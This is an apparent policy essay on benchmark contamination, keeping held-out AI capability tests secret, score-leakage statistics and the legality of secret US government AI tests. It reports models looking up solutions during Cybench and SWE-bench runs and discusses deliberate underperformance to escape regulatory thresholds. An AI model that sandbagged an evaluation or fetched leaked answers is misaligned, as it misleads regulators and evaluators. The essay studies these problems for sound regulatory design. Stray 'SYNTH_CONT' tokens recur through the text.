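Developers most often look for overlapping text. They cut each test question into short runs of words or characters, search the training data for the same runs, and remove the documents that match. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method misses almost all reworded questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the near-copies they had confirmed, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 11% of the near-copies for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

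People outside an AI company usually can't search its training data, so they search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained both the correct answer and over 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. A developer could have trained on these questions, but the result doesn't show that any developer did.

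An evaluator can also probe a model's memory. Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked six models to restore it. The models did so 14% of the time on average, although knowing the subject is little help in guessing the exact wording of a wrong answer. Their headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is less convincing because it includes partial matches and cases where a model filled in a single missing word from the question, which a good reader can often guess from the rest of the sentence. Memory probes also miss near-copies of test questions, which can raise a model's score without giving it the exact text to recite.

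**Twin questions** let an evaluator check for contamination without seeing the training data. The evaluator writes a second version of each question that requires the same knowledge, gives the model both, and compares the scores. A much lower score on the new version suggests that the model was relying on familiar wording. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions so that each referred to its main subject by a property or an event instead of a name. Average accuracy fell 19.8 points on the law questions, from 63.5% to 43.7%. It fell just as much in ethics, but only 2.1 points in history.

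The law result is striking but does not establish that contamination caused the fall. There were only about 17 law questions, so the fall amounts to about three questions per model. An indirect reference also adds a step to the problem, which could cause mistakes even for someone who had never seen the original. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose overall score didn't fall. Law wasn't among the fifteen most exposed subjects in the web search, and the paper supports the link partly with its figure for accounting. The average fall is also uncertain. It is 7.0 points in the results by model and 11.5 in the results by subject, although both should cover the same answers.

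Other twin tests, which compare scores on original and rewritten questions, have found no sign of contamination. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, every model tested scored slightly higher on rewritten questions from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, than on the originals. Anthropic left another visual test out of its results because it was too hard to make equivalent versions of many of the images.

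Twin questions can also miss contamination when training on one set raises scores on both. In the MuSR experiment, training on exact copies of half the questions raised accuracy to 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. An evaluator comparing the two halves would have found a gap of 0.6 points and cleared the model, although accuracy had risen by more than 21 points on both.

Another check is to compare models released before and after a test was written, since a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. They used each model's score on an older test, MATH-500, to predict its AIME score, then checked whether models released after the competition beat the prediction by more than earlier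 ones. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15), and they don't rule out a modest effect. A release date is only a rough guide to when training ended. The result is also an average over many models, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether a particular model's score is contaminated.

Some test makers add a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, to their files. Developers can filter any document that contains it from their training data, and evaluators can check whether a model can complete it. This works only while the string stays attached to the tasks. A forum post discussing a question won't include the string, and a model might learn the string from a page that contains no tasks.

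Evaluators detect answers found during the test by reading the record of what the model did. Wang and colleagues check the web addresses an agent visits, measure how much text each page shares with the question, and ask another model whether the page gives the answer. On one benchmark, this caught 83% of the leaks that human reviewers had found, with no false alarms. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has several models review each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI found that models had solved a task by looking up the solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a hacking test, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. These checks need complete records, but many commercial agents show only a final answer and a list of sources.

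Detecting exposure does not establish how much it changed the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a better way to measure the effect. After finding 11 leaked answers in one run of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight. Anthropic also found 11 leaks for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five of those problems on the rerun. Marking all 22 as failures would have removed 13 correct answers that the models could reach without the leaks.

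### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason, along with the faulty checks described earlier. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from open-source projects that many developers use to train their models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the official fix or the task's wording for some tasks. Google's model reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID.

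The faulty checks made the contamination worse because some required a function or setting that the task description never mentioned, so a good programmer who hadn't seen the official fix would probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included, from memory, the software release that introduced the unmentioned setting. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, enough to matter when the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 the model solved from memory, so this doesn't show that contamination explains the rise. A regulator could use the same effect to detect contamination by planting a few tasks that nobody should be able to pass without having seen the answer.

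OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Meanwhile, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A legislature that had written the first test into law and then followed OpenAI's advice would have had to amend its statute twice.

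### METR's public and private tasks

If most of a test is private, evaluators can check for contamination by leaving out the public tasks and seeing whether the result changes. In METR's time-horizon suite, 34 of the 228 tasks (about 15%) are public. When METR recalculated its results without them in March 2026, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If a law had set a threshold of eight hours, the model would have exceeded it on the full suite but not on the private tasks alone.

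The evidence points more towards chance than contamination as the cause of this fall. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones in question. Nearly all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on four of them, including one where it always succeeded and Opus 4.5 always failed. These tasks involve optimising something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of work elsewhere too. METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

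That explanation seems right, partly because all five RE-Bench tasks are public, so leaving out the public tasks also removed an entire kind of work from the suite. A model that was unusually good at that work would do worse without those tasks even if it had never seen them. A regulator who wants to use this check should match public and private tasks by subject and length from the start. The next section covers how to keep the private tasks private.

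### When a high score brings duties

Researchers developed most of these methods for leaderboards, where a high score helps to sell a model, so the methods are mainly designed to detect scores that are too high. A law that attaches duties to high scores reverses part of the incentive to score well. If contamination raises a model's score, the developer could face months of extra work for a model that lacks the ability. This gives developers a new reason to keep test material out of training.

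It also means that a developer gains from a score that is too low. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which proposes a way to identify the EU's high-impact models, therefore discusses measures to stop companies from underperforming on purpose. Deliberate underperformance is a separate problem from contamination and may be more serious, since it lets a dangerous model escape the law. A clean training set doesn't prevent it, and secrecy alone wouldn't either, because a developer can prefer a worse result without knowing the questions.

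The proposal is also vulnerable to contamination. It names MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval as suitable benchmarks. All four are public, and near-copies of other exercises added 12 points to scores on HumanEval. The proposal would also base the threshold on a reference model's score. If that model had more exposure to the tests than other models, the threshold would be too high for them.

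A regulator can use the commercial incentive to score well, which developers still have because they advertise their models' abilities to customers. If a model does well in a launch announcement and badly in the official test, the developer has to explain the difference, and it would be embarrassing to admit that the published scores were contaminated. This check is less effective for abilities that companies don't advertise, such as help with weapons.

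The change of incentive also affects how far to trust a developer's statements. When Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on METR's public tasks, it was defending a good result. Under an eight-hour law, the same statement would have been more credible because it would have hurt Anthropic, by supporting the score that put the model over the threshold. A developer in that position would be tempted to claim contamination instead.

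### Who should have to prove contamination

The developer should have to raise contamination as a defence and produce evidence for it, because it holds the training data, knows when training ended and benefits if a high score is discarded. Otherwise a regulator would have to prove that no copy or near-copy of any task appeared in data it has never seen. Even the Olmo team, with full access to its own training data, missed contamination affecting half of ZebraLogic.

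Evidence of exposure shouldn't be enough by itself to cancel the result. Gemini's score barely changed although it had visited pages with the answers to most of the questions, and nearly every large model has probably seen something close to a public test. If exposure were a complete defence, developers would have less reason to keep tests out of their training data, and a leak would help every developer that wanted to avoid the duty. The developer should have to show that exposure probably moved the model across the cut score.

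The fairest way to settle whether exposure raised a score is usually a new test. Once a developer produces credible evidence of exposure, such as an outside examiner's finding that its data contains test questions, the burden should pass to the regulator to run the model on new tasks of the same kinds and lengths. The regulator controls the tasks, and retesting is more reliable than having a court work out how a few documents among billions affected the score. If the regulator has no new tasks, the result is inconclusive and, as with a saturated test, a light duty is easier to keep in place than a ban on release.

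When a model scores below the threshold, no one needs to prove ordinary contamination, because a model that falls short even with leaked answers would probably fall short without them. A regulator that suspects deliberate underperformance should have to support that accusation. To do so, it would need records that only the developer has, so the law would have to require developers to keep them and hand them over.

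Reddy and Karmakar argue that developers should disclose when earlier exposure to a test has materially influenced their scores, and that regulators should require contamination checks and tests outside the training data. They are concerned about inflated scores misleading customers and courts, but the same disclosures would help a regulator judge a developer that wanted its score lowered. The duty to disclose would have to apply to every developer the test covers. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the contamination in Olmo 3 only because its makers had published their data, and they warn against treating that model as unusually contaminated. A rule that counted such findings against a developer would reward secrecy unless it also required competitors to open their data to an examiner.

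## Held-out tests: how they are kept secret and how they wear out

To retest a model fairly, a regulator needs tasks that the developer has never seen. A *held-out test* is one whose tasks and answers the evaluators keep from developers and out of training data. Each use weakens this secrecy, even if everyone keeps their word, because running the test shows the tasks to the model and acting on the result reveals something about the answers.

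### What has to stay secret, and from whom

A developer that has only the tasks can get its own staff to solve them or train a model on near-copies. Having the answers too makes this easier. The scoring code is almost as sensitive because it contains the conditions a solution must meet, and a model trained to meet them may pass without being able to do the work. Transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, are also sensitive but easy to overlook. They contain the task and everything the model tried, often including the attempt that worked.

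The model has to see the tasks but should never be able to reach the answers or the scoring code, so evaluators need to keep both off any machine that an AI agent is working on. They mainly need to keep the test secret from the developer, but contractors who write tasks for several clients could also leak it, as could anyone who might discuss a memorable question on a forum. The cut score and a general description of the work can be public. The next section covers whether a regulator may lawfully keep the rest secret.

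A law that attaches duties to high scores creates another reason to keep the test tasks secret. A developer that knew the tasks could avoid those duties by training its model to fail them and very little else, and its customers would probably not notice. If it didn't know the tasks, it would have to make the model worse at whole kinds of work, which would cost it sales.

### How a test leaks when nobody cheats

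Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders the weights, the numbers that make up the model. An evaluator therefore usually sends each task to the developer's servers. Encryption protects the task on the way, but the servers have to decrypt it before the model can read it. The developer then has a copy of the task and the model's reply. If the model is working as an agent, the developer may also have every file the model opened and every error message it received.

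A held-out test can leak through ordinary business practice. Developers keep logs for a while to find faults and detect misuse. A test of hacking or of dangerous biology looks a lot like misuse, so an automatic filter may flag it and send it to a human reviewer. Months later, another team may base new training tasks on stored traffic without knowing that some of it came from a government test. The developer never receives the answer key this way, but its engineers and its next model can often work out the answers.

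The available remedies are all partial. A contract can forbid the developer to keep test traffic, but the evaluator can't easily check that it complies. Anonymous accounts hide the test among ordinary traffic, but the developer will log it with the rest. Running the model on the evaluator's own computers keeps the tasks from the developer, but the developer has to trust a government office with the model's weights, its most valuable files. The safest course is to treat a task as used up once it has been sent to a developer's server, but this is expensive when each task takes weeks to write.

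These measures protect the text of the test. A developer can also learn about a test from its scores, without seeing a single question.

### What each score gives away

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the term "adaptive overfitting" for the problem that a test is no longer an independent check once a developer has seen one model's score and built the next model in response. If a test has *n* questions and the developer has received *k* scores, the next score can differ from the model's true ability by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*).

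Random guessing is enough to show where this formula comes from. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and a developer submits random answers. The score will typically differ from 500 by about 13. If one set of random answers scores 513, each answer in that set is right with probability 51.3% instead of 50%. A set that scores 487 is just as useful, because the developer can reverse every answer to get 513.

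One such hint is barely better than a guess. After *k* rounds, however, the developer has *k* hints about every question and can follow the majority. The hints add up in proportion to *k*, while the random disagreements among them grow only in proportion to √*k*, so the majority's advantage over guessing is roughly √*k* times that of a single hint. A single hint's advantage is proportional to 1/√*n*, because luck moves the score by about √*n* questions out of *n*. The majority's advantage is therefore roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*).

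| Scores received (*k*) | √(*k*/*n*) for *n* = 1,000 | Expected gain from submitting the best random set again | Expected gain from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 2.4 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 32 points | 4.0 points | 10 points |

None of this gain is real, because the program would still get only half of a new set of questions right. The formula gives the rate of growth but omits a constant factor, which is about one third for this method. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, report that √(*k*/*n*) is also the worst-case rate for two-option questions, so a cleverer method could raise the constant but not the rate.

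Real models already answer many of the questions reliably, which leaves less to gain. Feldman and colleagues suggest applying the formula to them by counting only the questions that remain hard and the answers that remain plausible. If a model reliably answers 800 of the 1,000 questions and can narrow each of the others down to two options, the majority vote would gain it about 43 questions after 100 rounds, or four points on the whole test. Having more plausible answers per question slows the drift further. On ImageNet, where a model sorts 50,000 test images into 1,000 categories, their best attack gained about 3% from 5,000 scores.

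Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found a way to use guessing on tasks with very many possible answers, such as writing a program. They took two real language models and used a random rule to choose which one answered each question, which turns any task into a choice between two options. They submitted thousands of these combinations to four language-model benchmarks, kept the ones that received favourable feedback, and chose the model for each question by a vote among them.

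Even when the benchmark reported only new record scores, the final combination was a false winner in 48.5% of trials on average, meaning that it ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. The figure rose to 95.2% when the benchmark also reported subject scores for each combination that no earlier one had matched or beaten in every subject. Reporting by subject lets many more submissions count as improvements in at least one subject, and each improvement reveals more about the questions. The final combination did not rank first on the fresh questions in any trial.

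These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a regulator would accept. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. They also cite reassuring evidence, including an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting.

One likely reason is that successive models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so each new score adds less information. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) replaces *k* in the bound with *k*^(1−α), where α is larger for more similar models. If α is 0.5, 100 scores count as only 10 in the bound.

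A regulator can keep the drift small by reporting only the overall result, but a developer that wants to contest a determination will need the breakdown by subject.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a method for answering many questions about a held-out data set without wearing it out. Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that an answer barely depends on any single item in the data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that people can use the method without understanding differential privacy, because it looks to them like an ordinary test.

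Adapted to a capability test, it would work as follows:

1. The developer submits a model along with an estimate of its score, for example from a public set of practice tasks.
2. The regulator runs the held-out test and compares the result with the estimate.
3. If they differ by less than a set amount, which the regulator varies slightly at random, it simply returns the developer's own figure. The developer learns only that its estimate was about right.
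4. If they differ by more, the regulator returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the regulator stops answering and needs a new test.

The original method takes the estimate from the model's training data, but Dwork and colleagues note that their proof works with estimates from any source. A regulator could therefore use the score in the developer's launch announcement. This would use up almost none of the test's secrecy unless the announced score was inaccurate, in which case it would count against the budget.

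Noise slows the drift considerably. According to Feldman and colleagues, it reduces the worst case from √(*k*/*n*) to roughly *k*^(1/4)/√*n*. For 1,000 questions and 100 scores, that is 10 points instead of 32, again ignoring constants. The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test, as long as large disagreements remain fairly rare.

However, the formal guarantee is much too demanding for a capability test. The theorem requires about 1.4 million questions to keep 100 answers within ten points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one disagreement. Proofs of this kind use very cautious constants, so the method may work well with far fewer questions, but a regulator with a few hundred tasks couldn't rely on the theorem in court.

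If the regulator added noise to the score that determines whether a duty applies, some models near the threshold would be regulated because of random chance. It seems better to base that decision on the exact score and add noise only to any other information the developer receives.

The Ladder, a related method for public rankings, gives feedback only when a model clearly beats the previous best. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) states that its error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and *n* questions. With 1,000 questions, that is about 23 percentage points after 100 submissions and 25 after 10,000, so the Ladder's main advantage is that the number of submissions hardly matters. A capability threshold is like a Ladder with only one score to beat, because the regulator only has to say whether a model is above or below it.

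### One pass-or-fail notice per model

In the worst case, a regulator does not solve the problem by sending only pass-or-fail notices. The majority-vote method uses only whether each set of answers scored above or below 500, so if the cut score is 500, a pass-or-fail notice is as useful as an exact score.

Dwork and colleagues provide an argument that limits how much luck can inflate a score. If a developer builds a model without any feedback from a test of *n* items, the chance that its score exceeds its true ability by *τ* or more (as a fraction of the whole test) is at most exp(−2*nτ*²). After *k* pass-or-fail notices there are 2^*k* possible histories, and each could have led the developer to submit a different model. The chance that the submitted model's score exceeds its true ability by *τ* or more is therefore at most 2^*k* × exp(−2*nτ*²). Setting this to 5% and solving for *τ* gives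 the margin of error that the regulator can guarantee.

With 1,000 questions, the margin is 3.9 points with no feedback, 7.0 points after 10 notices and 19 points after 100. It still grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*). On the 100-task test in the invented three-hour law, the margin is 12 points before any feedback and 22 after 10 notices, which is too wide to be very useful.

Most real notices reveal less than this because most results are predictable. If the cut score were 700, the random guesser would fail every time and learn nothing. Dwork and colleagues use this fact in a second method, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions until it has given a set number of unexpected answers. If at most two of 100 notices are unexpected, there are 5,051 possible sequences of notices instead of 2^100, and the guaranteed margin falls from 19 points to 7.6.

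The developer also needs a finished model, or at least a new version of one, for each notice. A developer that gets three or four notices a year can't run anything like a majority vote. If the results are public, it can also learn from its competitors' notices, but their models weren't designed to extract information from the test. With one notice per model, the test will probably leak through the developer's servers long before it leaks through the notices.

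A developer can also exploit repeated submissions, without any statistics, by submitting versions of a model until one falls below the cut score by luck. Under the three-hour law, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 8% chance of falling short this way. If its developer could submit ten slightly different versions and their luck were independent, the chance of at least one falling short would be 57%. The real figure would be lower because versions of the same model tend to fail the same tasks, but the developer could still release whichever version escaped the duty. A regulator should therefore count submissions. Once it finds one version above the threshold, it should apply that finding to close variants until the developer shows that they lack the ability.

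### Semi-private sets and sponsors

ARC Prize deals with leaks by sorting the tasks in its ARC-AGI reasoning tests according to who might see them. For ARC-AGI-2 it made three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize calls the second set semi-private because it uses the set to test commercial models through their developers' servers, so the developers could in principle see the tasks. It reserves the private set for competition entries that run without internet access on machines the organisers control.

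The private set is the safest, but the models that a capability law is mainly about run on their developers' servers, and a regulator that tested them there would make the set semi-private. Unless the law gives the regulator the power to run models on secure machines, the official test will be semi-private at best.

Scores leak information about the tasks even when the tasks are kept offline. Competitors in four ARC competitions received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks from the first version of the test, and the foundation acknowledged the risk of overfitting in its 2024 technical report. For those numbers √(*k*/*n*) is 10, or 1,000 percentage points, so the formula puts no useful limit on how inflated the scores could be. The scores weren't necessarily badly inflated, because ARC tasks have a huge number of possible answers and few competitors were trying to extract the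 answer key.

OpenAI paid for the original problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test from the research institute Epoch AI, and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many people learned this only after OpenAI had announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

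There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders couldn't check. Comparing a model's scores on the 50 reserved problems and the other 250 would be a weak test, because if the model solved about half of the problems, a gap of up to 15 points could easily be chance. A government could still charge developers for the cost of an official test, as long as the fees went into a common fund and paying them gave no access to the tasks.

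### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency, began building a more general service for held-out testing, called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations contribute unreleased data sets, each with a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a "sequestered" environment, meaning one closed to outsiders. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

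The programme is still small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, but the road map aims for hundreds. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them measures a dangerous ability, and no legal duty depends on the results. NIST warns against expecting a model to perform similarly on other data and tasks.

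Collecting data from many owners is a good way to get material that has never been online, and a regulator could do the same. NIST's publication plan would suit a legal test less well, because it includes a leaderboard with each model's score on each data set. This kind of detailed feedback did the most damage in Allouah and Duchi's experiments. The leaderboard is reasonable for a research programme meant to help developers understand their models. For an official threshold test, the regulator could publish the determination and withhold individual scores until it retires the tasks.

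### The FDA's conditions for reusing test data

Medical regulators already have rules for reusing secret test data. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, addressed the subject in its September 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection devices, which are programs that mark possible abnormalities on medical scans. The agency recognises that scans with confirmed diagnoses are hard to obtain, and that a program can become tuned to a test set through repeated use, whether or not anyone intends it. It discourages reuse, and it asks manufacturers that want to reuse data anyway to show that this doesn't bias the results unreasonably. It recommends that they keep an audit trail and take these precautions:

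- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time
- retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods
- set a small, fixed limit on the number of times they use any one case
- maintain a firewall, so that nobody outside the regulatory assessment team, least of all the people developing the program, has access to the data or sees more than summary results
- log every use of the data, including who had access, the test conditions and the results

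A companion document, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers studies in which doctors read scans with the program's help, and adds that each study should use new readers. AI tests that measure how much a model helps people with a task should also use new participants each time, because participants also learn from taking a test.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and it puts the firewall inside the manufacturer because the manufacturer usually holds the test data. An AI regulator would hold the tasks itself, which is safer, but it would have to send them to the developer's servers. The regulator would therefore need a second firewall inside the developer, between the people who can read test traffic and the people who train models, and a log that it can inspect.

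A regulator can work out the cost of a secret test from the limit on how often each task is used. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks, draws 100 for each model and uses each task at most three times. The pool is then enough for 30 tests. If the regulator tests 24 models a year, it has to write 800 new tasks a year. If each task took a specialist a week to write, this would be full-time work for about 17 people. A government could afford that, but it is far more than most benchmark makers can manage. Random draws also vary in difficulty, so the regulator would have to balance each draw by subject and length.

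The FDA also asks manufacturers to report results separately for reused cases and for cases they have never used before. A regulator could run this direct check for wear on every model at no extra cost. As with FrontierMath's reserved problems, small differences would be hard to detect. If 200 of 1,000 tasks were new and a model solved about half, a gap of less than eight points between its scores on new and reused tasks could be chance, so the check would probably catch a serious leak but miss a slight one. Pooling results from several models would make it more sensitive.

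Retired tasks can still be useful. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into practice material after each round. If a regulator published its retired tasks, developers could see what the test was like and use them to make the estimates that a reusable holdout depends on.

### Why secrecy can matter without delaying saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with public test data were no more likely to be saturated than private ones. There could still be a strong case for secrecy, even if a much larger sample gave the same result, because hiding the questions doesn't stop models from improving. If the longest task takes a person 12 hours and the leading models can handle 100-hour tasks, they will score near the top whether or not anyone has seen the questions.

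Secrecy protects the accuracy of each score until the test saturates. In the earlier example of an unnoticed leak under the three-hour law, keeping the tasks secret would have prevented most of the false positives, even if the test had saturated on the same date.

The saturation index is also a poor way to detect the benefit of secrecy. If a leak raised all five leading models' scores by eight points, every score would be wrong, but the gaps between them, and so the index, would hardly change. A leak to only one of the five could make a benchmark look less saturated, because that model would move ahead of the others.

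## Secret tests and the right to know and contest the rule

Keeping a test secret makes its scores more accurate, but it also lets a government impose a duty on a company based on questions the company has never seen. Critics compare this to enforcing an unpublished law. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much of the rule is in the test.

### Is a hidden test a hidden rule?

The argument against secret tests has two premises. People must be able to know a rule before it binds them, and a test that decides who has a duty is part of the rule. If both are true, a secret test keeps part of the rule secret, and a government shouldn't enforce that rule.

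Few people would dispute the first premise, because a company that can't find out what the law requires can't plan for it or show a court that an official misapplied it. But the premise covers only what the law requires, not how officials check compliance. The tax code is public even though tax authorities don't publish exactly how they choose whom to audit.

The usual reply to the second premise is that test questions are evidence, not law. A trainee doctor who sits a licensing exam knows the syllabus but not the questions. If she fails, it is because she lacked knowledge the profession had told her she would need. The questions only help the examiners find out whether she has that knowledge, and they would be useless if she had seen them first.

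This works for doctors because the syllabus exists separately from the questions. If only the questions define the ability, hiding them hides the rule. Suppose a law covers models with "advanced programming ability" and defines it no further. Two teams each write a secret test of 100 tasks with a cut score of 50. One team's tasks each take a person an hour, and the other's take eight hours. Under the formula from the invented three-hour law, a model with a three-hour horizon would solve about 75 of the first team's tasks and 27 of the second's. The law would cover the model under the first test but not the second, and both teams could fairly claim to have followed the statute.

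If the legislature had written "a time horizon of three hours or more in programming", the first team would have had to set its cut score at 75 and the second at 27. The two tests would then agree about most models, and a developer could know what the law required without seeing the tasks. So a reasonable way to judge a secret test is to ask whether a second team, working only from the published description, would put the threshold in about the same place. If it wouldn't, the hidden questions are part of the rule rather than just evidence of whether a model meets it.

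Even with a clear published definition, a developer often can't tell what a model can do until after training and testing it. The definition also doesn't show that the regulator applied the rule correctly. Some tasks may have faulty answer keys, or the evaluators may have allowed two attempts instead of one. A developer therefore needs some access to the evidence to contest a determination.

### The US classified benchmark

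Executive Order 14409 does badly by this standard, because its only public description of the ability tested is "advanced cyber capabilities". One team could take that to mean finding common bugs in a website, and another, breaking into a bank without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies have classified both the benchmark and the threshold.

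The order makes the benchmark classified but not the voluntary framework for reviewing models, although news coverage often treats the two as one secret. On 3 August 2026 an unnamed official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official added that its being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit to obtain the text. The announcement covered only the framework, and no public statement seems to confirm that the benchmark is finished, so officials may be running a review procedure for models above a threshold that they haven't yet set.

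Companies that have seen the framework may not know much more about the threshold than the public does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. A threshold based on the state of the art would also depend on competitors' models, so a developer would need to know about those as well as its own. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a developer might learn that its model is covered only after paying for training and planning the launch.

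The secrecy also gives companies unequal access to the framework. Officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Firms that were not at the meeting may decline to take part because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In September, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

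On paper, the order binds no company, so a defender could fairly say that there is no rule for anyone to know. However, the NSA can assess a model without its developer's agreement, and the order has the agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never see its own result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He seems right about the label, and developers have good reason to worry about what might follow from it, because the government restricted Anthropic's models in June.

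The order also concentrates authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. This is one reading of the order's ambiguous wording. Many regulators also write and apply their own rules, but they usually have to publish a draft and take comments on it first. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the classified criteria won't go through that process. Combining both roles with secret criteria is worrying because a mistake in the benchmark could affect every determination without anyone outside the government being able to notice.

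Outsiders have also lost a source of information about how the government tests models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carry out the order. The article relies on Wall Street Journal reporting that cites unnamed sources. CAISI's reports covered its own assessments, not the NSA's, but they let outside researchers compare a government result with their own.

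Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposed a set of minimum standards in Tech Policy Press in August. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She wants the government to publish:

- the categories of capability that make a model covered
- the standard of evidence
- the process by which the NSA's director decides
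- yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended

A developer should also get a written explanation of any determination, with narrow redactions, and be able to appeal to a different government authority. If a review passes its deadline without a decision, the developer should be free to release the model.

Most of this wouldn't weaken the test, because a yearly count of reviews doesn't help anyone answer a test question. It would be harder to meet her demand that developers be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. They can do so when the rule is based on training compute, but a model's abilities are much harder to forecast. A published threshold and some practice tasks would let developers test early versions of the model during training, which is probably as close as a capability test can get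 to making review predictable.

### The official case for secrecy

The most detailed official defence of the secrecy so far is the government's reply to Protect Democracy's lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. They include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on exemptions for commercial secrets, internal deliberations and legal advice, and on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information.

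The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but in August the administration described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have described it wrongly, or someone may have classified all or part of it later. The commercial argument is easier to accept for the 28 records that are messages naming the "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release. The government says it drew those names from confidential customer lists, but such lists have nothing to do with the definition of a covered model.

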